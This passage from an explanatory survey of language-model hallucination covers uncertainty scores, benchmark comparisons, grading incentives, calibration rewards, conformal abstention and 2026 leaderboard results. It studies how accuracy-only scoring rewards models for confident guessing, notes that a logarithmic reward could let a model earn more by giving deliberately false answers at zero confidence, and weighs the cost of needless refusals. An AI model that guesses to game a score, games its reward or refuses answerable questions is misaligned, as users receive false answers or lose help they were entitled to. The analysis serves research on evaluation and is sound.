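Adding more training data in the same proportions would not change the popularity ratio, though the extra examples might help the network learn the distinction. According to the fitted law, adding only examples of the rare statement should reduce the errors.

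Comparing the probabilities from two prompts can reveal errors that the probabilities from one prompt do not. Zhang and colleagues remove a word from the prompt and check how much the probabilities change. Suppose a user asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model gives the Canadian Yoshua Bengio a probability of 0.50 and an African researcher 0.10. Without the word "African", the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.01. Including the word makes the African researcher ten times as probable and Bengio slightly less probable, so choosing the answer with the largest increase gives the African researcher. This method raised accuracy on overshadowed facts, but only to 46.8% for Llama 2 and 49.5% for Mistral.

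### Misconceptions learned from text

A model can also be confident in a falsehood because its training texts repeat it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) studied this with *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions about misconceptions. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The models tested, including GPT-3 and GPT-2, are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

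Pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, so a myth repeated in 80% of the texts that answer a question should get a probability of about 0.8. A larger model may match this frequency more closely and so repeat the myth more often. About eight in ten sampled answers would agree on the myth, and training on more text of the same kind would not change this. Adding texts that correct the myth could help, as could post-training that rewards true answers.

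As with the capitals and birthdays, a model can be calibrated on average and still make too many confident errors on questions like these, because the questions target widely repeated false claims.

### Are these errors rare effects of unusual prompts?

The TrapQA questions were designed to mislead, and Hu and colleagues do not claim that their error rates apply to ordinary use. Simhi and colleagues also chose settings that might cause errors. However, they fixed the prompts before the main experiments and report that many other prompts had also caused errors in early trials. None of these studies measured how often confident errors about known facts occur in real conversations.

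Many of the errors depend on the prompt. In Simhi and colleagues' study, the overlap between all errors in the two settings was 30–50%. If both settings produced equal numbers of errors, between a third and just over half of the errors in one did not occur in the other. Asking a question in several settings could therefore expose many errors that repeated sampling in one setting would miss. It would be less useful for detecting misconceptions, which a model may repeat however the question is worded.

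Even when confident errors are a minority of all errors, they can be most of those that remain after a system withholds low-probability answers. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 30 of them confident. If the system catches 60 of the 70 uncertain errors and none of the confident ones, 40 errors reach the user, and 30 of those are confident.

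## Forty-six uncertainty scores compared on four hallucination tasks

Researchers have tested uncertainty scores on different models and questions and marked the answers in different ways, so the published results are hard to compare. Agnimo and colleagues therefore ran 46 scores on the same answers, in four tasks with different definitions of hallucination. Scores that did well on one task often did badly on another. On two of the tasks, counting the tokens in an answer worked as well as or better than nearly all the scores.

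### Tasks, models and software

The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. In the document task, RAGTruth, a model had to rely on a supplied text. Human annotators had marked passages in its answers that contradicted the text or were not supported by it, and an answer with at least one marked passage counted as a hallucination.

The other three tasks come from HalluLens and use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. PreciseWikiQA contains short factual questions, and LongWiki requires long factual answers. NonExistentRefusal contains questions about invented entities, which a model should decline to answer. Llama-3.1-70B, acting as a judge, labelled the answers to all three.

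The models hallucinated in 57–67% of the document answers and got 86–93% of the short answers wrong. Between 74% and 89% of the long answers fell below the quality threshold, and the models failed to decline 83–96% of the questions about invented entities.

RAGTruth supplies annotated answers without token probabilities. The researchers recovered these by teacher forcing, which means running each answer back through the model that wrote it. At each step, the model receives the prompt and the answer so far, and the program records the probability of the next token in the answer. If the answer says "The meeting took place in Geneva", the program records the probability of "Geneva" after "in", even if the model assigns a higher probability to "Vienna". The text and its annotations therefore stay the same.

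Scores based on several samples are less directly tied to these annotated answers, because the program drew ten new samples for each prompt. Disagreement among those samples reflects the prompt rather than the particular answer the annotators read.

*LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced a Python library of uncertainty scores, which Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) turned into a benchmark in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. For each prompt, the library computes the token probabilities, samples and comparisons of meaning once and uses them for every score, so differences between scores cannot come from different samples.

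### Results by task

The table gives the AUROC for some of the leading and best-known scores, averaged over the three models. The last column is the average over the four tasks.

| Score | Documents | Short answers | Long answers | Invented entities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
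| CocoaMSP | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| LUQ | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

CocoaMSP combines sequence probability with disagreement among samples, and LUQ measures how much the samples entail one another. AttentionScore uses the model's attention weights. The number of tokens is a baseline, not one of the 46 scores.

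Most scores did best on short factual questions, but even there none averaged much above 0.75. A program that compared the answer with the correct one reached 0.90, so most errors were detectable with outside information. On long answers, a similar comparison with the relevant Wikipedia page reached only 0.67, barely above LUQ.

Semantic entropy's 0.42 on documents means that it was usually lower for hallucinated answers than for faithful ones. This may be partly because the library adds up the full sequence probabilities in each group of answers with the same meaning, without the length correction that Farquhar and colleagues used in their standard version. Suppose two samples differ in meaning and have 100 and 120 tokens, each token with a probability of 0.9. The shorter sample gets 89% of the total, and the entropy is 0.34 instead of the 0.69 that two equal shares would give. With long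 answers, one sample can easily dominate in this way and make the model look certain.

### How well rankings carry over

Agnimo and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare rankings of the scores. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs of scores that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

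When the same model was tested on different tasks, the average τ between the rankings of the scores was only 0.09 to 0.13. This means two tasks' rankings put about 55% of the pairs of scores in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. When different models were tested on the same task, τ was 0.71 on long answers, 0.66 on short answers, 0.34 on documents and 0.30 on invented entities, so 65–86% of the pairs were in the same order.

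One of the best scores on Mistral's short answers estimates the number of distinct meanings from how strongly the samples entail each other. Its AUROC is 0.81 on those answers but 0.29 on Mistral's document answers, which is worse than chance. Reversing the score would give 0.71 on the document answers, but a developer would need labelled document answers to know that.

A fixed reversal also cannot correct every score. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an answer's internal representation lies from typical training examples. On invented entities, its AUROC was 0.18 for the smaller Llama model and 0.60 for the larger one. It was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

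The tasks probably favour different scores because disagreement between outputs means different things in each. Two summaries of a document can differ and both be faithful, just as some questions have several right answers.

Even within the document task, the best score can depend on how one measures errors. The researchers ranked the scores separately for contradictions and for unsupported additions. When they asked only whether an answer contained such an error, the two AUROC rankings correlated at 0.61 to 0.93. When they instead measured how much withholding uncertain answers reduced the share of text in marked passages, the correlations were negative for all three models.

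### Why sequence probability is a strong baseline

The sequence score, the negative logarithm of an answer's probability, is one of the simplest of the 46. It doesn't require extra samples or a second model, yet its average AUROC was only 0.03 below that of CCP, the best score in the table.

One reason is that the more elaborate scores rank answers similarly. CocoaMSP multiplies the sequence score by a measure of how much the samples differ, and CCP also multiplies together a value for every token. These three scores' rankings of individual answers had pairwise correlations of at least 0.78.

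Unlike perplexity, the sequence score also increases with length. If longer answers are more often wrong, averaging over tokens discards useful information, although dependence on length is usually considered a flaw. The AUROCs for Llama-2-13B show how much averaging affects the detection of wrong answers.

| Task | Number of tokens | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
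| Short answers | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Long answers | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Invented entities | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

Of the usable long answers, 99.45% reached the 256-token limit. Dividing by length therefore hardly changes their ranking, and sequence probability and perplexity have the same AUROC.

On invented entities, the sequence score and perplexity give opposite results. Suppose the model declines one question in 40 tokens, with an average negative log-probability of 0.5, and answers another with an invented 200-token description, with an average of 0.2. The sequence scores are 20 and 40, so the sequence score correctly ranks the invented description as more uncertain. Perplexity ranks the refusal as more uncertain because the model was less sure of each token on average. The sequence score gets the order right only because the false answer is longer, so counting tokens would give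 the same order.

### Separating length from uncertainty

In the document task, Llama-2-13B hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. For this model, an answer's token count predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty score. AttentionScore came closest, at 0.69.

A similar pattern could appear even if the error rate per sentence were the same in long and short answers, because one unsupported passage makes the whole answer a hallucination. If each sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of 18-sentence answers would contain at least one.

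A score that measures only length can have a high AUROC across all answers without helping to choose between answers of similar length. For example, if 27 of 100 answers from the shortest fifth and 85 of 100 from the longest fifth are hallucinations, a score of 0 for every short answer and 1 for every long one has an AUROC of 0.79 across all 200 answers, but exactly 0.5 within each group.

Agnimo and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC within each fifth. The token count's average AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. For Mistral, sequence probability and CCP stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups, so they contained information that length does not explain. For both Llama models, they were near or below 0.5. AttentionScore's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.77 for Llama-2-13B as answers got longer, but showed no such trend for Mistral.

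Answers within these groups still differ somewhat in length. The comparison also does not show that length causes hallucination, since longer answers may, for example, come from harder prompts. The researchers could not repeat the check on LongWiki or NonExistentRefusal because too many answers stopped at the length limit.

Detectors that use a model's internal representations can have related problems. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the leading methods' success on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation in the data. With that correlation controlled for, these methods did no better than supervised linear probes. On data unlike the training data, all the methods analysed performed close to chance.

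### How word overlap inflated earlier results

Length can also distort the labels. Many earlier tests labeled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order.

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One of the answer's six words matches, and the answer contains the whole reference, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. ROUGE-L combines these into a score of 0.29, so the correct answer is labeled a hallucination. The wrong answer "born in 1985" scores 0.67 against the reference "born in 1958" and is labeled correct.

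*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) compared ROUGE-L and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, with three human annotators on 200 answers. The annotators agreed with 40% of the hallucination labels from ROUGE-L and 74% of those from the judge. Both methods caught 96% of the hallucinations that the annotators found. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L is probably more accurate on ordinary answers than these figures suggest.

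The researchers then evaluated detectors with both kinds of label on three sets of questions. For Mistral-7B on real Google searches, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L to 0.584 with the judge, a drop of 31%. (The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score.) Semantic entropy was more stable, and its average AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.782 to 0.712.

The inflation was not universal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose slightly under the judge for both perplexity (from 0.715 to 0.725) and semantic entropy (from 0.751 to 0.760). The inflation also does not apply directly to the AUROCs that Farquhar and colleagues reported for sentence-length answers, because GPT-4 graded those answers.

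Janiak and colleagues isolated the effect of length by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. Four repetitions raised the AUROC on the Google searches from 0.852 to 0.964. When a grader penalises length, a detector that responds to length gets a higher AUROC, even if neither finds more errors.

Length still helped detect wrong answers with the judge's labels, because those answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included five solved examples, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. A token count is therefore a useful baseline even with better labels.

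Other automatic measures have similar weaknesses. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six sets of hallucination metrics on four datasets and 37 language models, and concluded that researchers need more robust metrics.

### Judge models and access to probabilities

Only the document task in the 46-score comparison used human labels. A Llama judge labelled the other tasks, and when Agnimo and colleagues replaced it with Qwen2.5-72B, the rankings of the scores hardly changed (correlations of at least 0.906). But the two judges' labels for Mistral's long answers matched only 72% of the time. A stable ranking does not show that the labels are right, and the researchers had not checked their judge against human judgements.

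The definition of a good long answer also affects the labels. LongWiki combines the share of claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims divided by 32. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 2 × 10/(10 + 32), or 0.48. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the answer counts as an error even though it contains no false claims. For Llama-2-13B, 1,262 answers fell below the threshold for accuracy alone, and 1,879 fell below it for the number of supported claims.

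The models are also small and date from 2023. The researchers used them for all four tasks because RAGTruth has human annotations only for a fixed set of answers, and they recommend repeating the comparison on larger and newer models. Llama-2-7B gave only 130 correct answers on the short-answer task and 72 correct refusals on the invented-entity task, so its results on both rest on few correct responses. More capable models may make different kinds of errors, which could change both the AUROCs and the rankings.

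The scores a user can compute depend on their access to the model. Sequence probability and CCP require token probabilities, and AttentionScore requires attention weights. If a service returns only text, a user can still sample several answers and compare their meanings. These text-only scores reached about 0.74 on short answers and 0.65 on long ones, but none averaged above 0.57 on documents or 0.52 on invented entities.

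## When should a model answer? Confidence thresholds and abstention

An uncertainty score prevents errors only if a system uses it to withhold answers. The right cutoff depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Once someone quantifies that difference, a short calculation gives the cutoff, as long as the model's confidence equals its chance of being right.

### The decision rule

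Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's best answer is right with probability c, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × L.

This is above 0 only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). If t is this threshold, the penalty L is t/(1 − t), which Kalai and colleagues propose for tests of language models. The table applies this penalty to an answer with a confidence of 0.4.

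| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 | Abstain |

The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would lower the threshold to two thirds, so a model with a confidence of 0.7 would gain 0.1 points on average by answering despite the instruction to abstain. The 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses 3.

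A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. If t is 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.75.

### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0. A model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 people with no information about them will get about ten right and 3,640 wrong. Its accuracy will still be higher than if it had abstained every time.

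Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test where every response scores either 1 or 0 and abstaining always scores 0. Some response must be right, and the number of plausible responses is finite, so at least one has a positive chance of being right. Giving that response scores more on average than abstaining.

They also examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. But its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so an invented answer could still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

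Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence in each answer would have a calibration error of zero.

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training favours models that guess because developers choose their data, training methods and models by accuracy scores. They want existing tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, as some school and university entrance exams do in their instructions, because they do not expect another specialised hallucination test to outweigh all the accuracy tests. A single model can then be the best at every confidence threshold. When the penalty is not stated, developers have to trade right answers against wrong ones without knowing how heavily an error counts.

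### Two models with similar accuracy

In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table apply the scoring rule to their figures, in points per 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
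| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. The other model scores higher under any error penalty above about 0.04, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold of only 4%. Neither model does well under the stricter scores, compared with the 0 that a model would get by never answering.

The comparison doesn't show whether o4-mini knew more or only guessed more. To find out, the journal version tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini twice, once with the plain questions and once with an instruction to always make a best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's barely changed, from 20.6% to 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had therefore trailed on the plain questions because it abstained more. But its error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%, so only about 9% of its extra guesses were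 right.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The same article tests whether the scoring method affects how appealing a simple safeguard looks. A model answers a question twice and checks whether its answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the results on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions when the prompt did not mention scoring. The error rates are derived from the published accuracy and net scores.

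| Model | Right / wrong without the safeguard | Right / wrong with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. With a penalty of 1, it improves every score.

The researchers then stated the scoring in the question, and the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, though, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that gain is not evidence about abstention.

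Stating the scoring in the prompt also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score per question rose from 0.02 to 0.22, close to the 0.21 that the safeguard achieved with the plain questions. Changing the prompt alone can thus make a model abstain more usefully.

The models still answered too often when the penalty for errors was high. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have scored higher by always abstaining. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

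A confidence threshold can fail when the model's confidence is inaccurate. In the question-answering test, GPT-5.6 Sol was 98% confident but right only 82% of the time. With 1 point for each right answer and a penalty of 9 for each wrong one, that confidence implies an average gain of 0.8 points per answer, but the model would lose 0.8.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A penalty for errors teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. A reward can instead encourage it to report the confidence itself, so that each user can apply a different threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question and then gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,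 the reward is

r − (q − r)².

The second term is the Brier score. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 receives a total of 0.99, and an incorrect answer with the same confidence receives −0.81.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports a confidence of q. The expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which is highest when q equals p. For an answer with a 0.4 chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.16 if the model reports 0.4, and −0.2 if it reports 1. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so it is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

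The logarithmic score would also reward honest reporting, but it could encourage deliberate errors, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. If the penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, an honest attempt with p = 0.4 has an expected reward of 0.40 − 0.67, or −0.27. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Whenever p is below about 0.65, the model therefore does better by giving an answer it knows is false and reporting a confidence of 0. Under the Brier score, such an answer also earns 0, but any honest attempt earns more.

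Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, on question types used in training and on others. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. RLCR also did better than classifiers trained to assign a confidence to finished answers.

Reporting confidence honestly earns the highest average reward over the training questions, but a model may still misjudge its chance of being right on particular kinds of question. The models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. With a single threshold, such a model would abstain on too many easy questions and answer too many hard ones.

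### Turning a score into an error guarantee

Conformal methods don't need calibrated confidence. They work with any score that tends to be higher for right answers. They use a calibration set of questions with known answers to find a cutoff that keeps errors below a chosen rate, and the model abstains when the score falls below that cutoff. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applied this to language models, and *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) also describes the procedure.

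Suppose a developer has 499 such questions and wants the system to give a wrong answer to at most 10% of new questions. A standard version of the method works as follows:

1. The model answers all 499 questions, and the developer records each answer's score and whether it is right.
2. The developer raises the cutoff until at most 49 wrong answers have scores at or above it.
3. For a new question, the system gives its answer only if the score reaches the cutoff.

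The limit is 49 because the new question may also produce an error, which would make 50 in 500. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 500. Its chance of being one of the errors above the cutoff is therefore at most 50/500, or 10%. The argument does not depend on what the score measures or how the model works.

The 10% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. The share of wrong answers among those it gives can be much higher, depending on how well the score ranks answers. The table assumes a model that would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and it ignores sampling error.

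| Score | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Questions declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks answers perfectly | 60 | 10 | 30 | 14% |
| Is unrelated to correctness | 15 | 10 | 75 | 40% |

Both systems meet the guarantee, but the second loses three quarters of its right answers and is no more reliable when it does answer. Confident falsehoods cause a similar loss. If the model gives wrong answers with the highest possible score to more than 10% of questions, it can meet the target only by declining every question, including those it would answer correctly.

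*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* uses a consistency score, for which the model samples several answers and judges how similar they are. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the method did about as well as scores based on log-probability. On a dataset with longer responses, it kept errors below the target and abstained considerably less often than those scores. This fits the evidence that differences in wording distort sequence probabilities more in long answers.

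The guarantee fails if new questions differ from the calibration questions. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions concern well-known facts, which the system answers wrongly 5% of the time, and 20% concern obscure facts, which it answers wrongly 30% of the time. The overall error rate is 10%. If users later ask about obscure facts 60% of the time, the rate doubles to 20%. Like calibration, the guarantee holds only on average across different kinds of question.

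### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Some newer tests do penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no web search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

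The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not fully right:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not answered).

Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly, and declines 2. Its hallucination rate is 80%, because it gave wrong answers to 8 of the 10 questions it didn't answer correctly. Another model answers 10 correctly and 18 incorrectly, and declines 72. Its rate is 20% (18 of 90), although it made more than twice as many errors and most of its answers were wrong.

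Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, with a net score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 follow with 48 and 46. The table compares Gemini 4 Carbon with Claude Fable 5.1. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores and the definitions above, so they may be off by a percentage point or so.

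| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partly right or not answered | about 37% | about 10% |
| "Hallucination rate" | 11% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of all the models. About 22% of its responses were wrong, which is roughly a quarter of those that were either right or wrong, so its rate of 69% is not the share of its answers that were false.

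Which of the two models scores higher depends on the threshold. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59. Gemini 4 Carbon takes the lead at a penalty of about 0.54, which corresponds to a threshold of 35%. At a penalty of 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, assuming neither changed its behaviour in response to the new penalty.

A low hallucination rate can also come from declining most questions. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, at 4%, but it was not among the top three by net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. In September, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate on the older question set, 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The net score can also reward declining. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models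 in the original test.

Artificial Analysis reported that the best net score on that older set rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 33 in April 2026, and to 44 in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led. Greater knowledge accounts for much of this rise. Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader in 2025, was right on 36% of the questions and wrong on about 31%. Fable 5.1 was right on 67% and wrong on about 24%, but its hallucination rate was higher, at about 73% compared with 49%. Fable 5.1 is not necessarily more prone to guessing, because the questions it didn't get right were fewer and probably harder.

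These error rates do not apply to everyday use. Jackson and colleagues selected questions that were hard for leading models, and a model with web search could look up many of the answers.

### Are grading incentives the main cause?

The incentive argument explains why an unsure model might still answer, but not where the false answer comes from. According to the pretraining theorems, base models make errors before any test rewards guessing, and OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the paper that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

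A model may also be confident in a wrong answer. If it gives a misconception a probability of 0.95, it will state that misconception even at a threshold of 0.9. The four models had been told the penalty for an error, so their negative scores at high penalties suggest that such overconfidence is common. Changing the scoring can reduce errors in low-confidence answers, but reducing confident errors requires better knowledge or better confidence estimates.

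Damani and colleagues' comparison is evidence that a right-or-wrong reward in training damages calibration, and the survey of benchmarks shows that popular tests use the same kind of scoring. But neither shows how strongly leaderboards influence the rewards that developers choose, and the experiment with the safeguard shows only which version would do better on a given score. Incentives are a plausible reason why guessing persists after post-training, but nobody has measured what share of hallucinations they cause.

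### What needless refusals cost

Every threshold above 0 also withholds some right answers. If a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.7 on 100 questions and the threshold is 0.75, it declines all 100 and withholds 70 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones. Declining is correct if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, because answering would score 70 − 90 = −20, but it is a poor choice for someone who can easily check the answers.

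In the SimpleQA experiment, the safeguard removed 19 wrong answers per 100 questions for Gemini 3 Pro, but also 10 right ones. For Grok 4, it removed 32 wrong answers and 13 right ones. The model that Gekhman and colleagues trained to say "I don't know" avoided about 35 wrong answers and lost about 7 right ones. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the trade was worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer was above 0.53 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.41 for Grok 4 and 0.2 for Gekhman and colleagues' model.

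No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. In their lecture notes, Kalai and colleagues compare wrongly expanding an acronym with misstating an elevator's capacity, which could be dangerous. A birthday may be trivia in one conversation and a means of identifying a hospital patient in another. According to the notes, in 2026 Anthropic used a net score with a penalty of 1, which still rewards guessing whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Users rarely state a threshold, so the model has to judge how serious an error would be as well as how likely it is.

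A model can also sometimes give a less specific answer instead of refusing. For Adam Kalai's birthday, "sometime in autumn" would be right and more useful than "I don't know", but it would get no credit on a test that accepts only an exact date.
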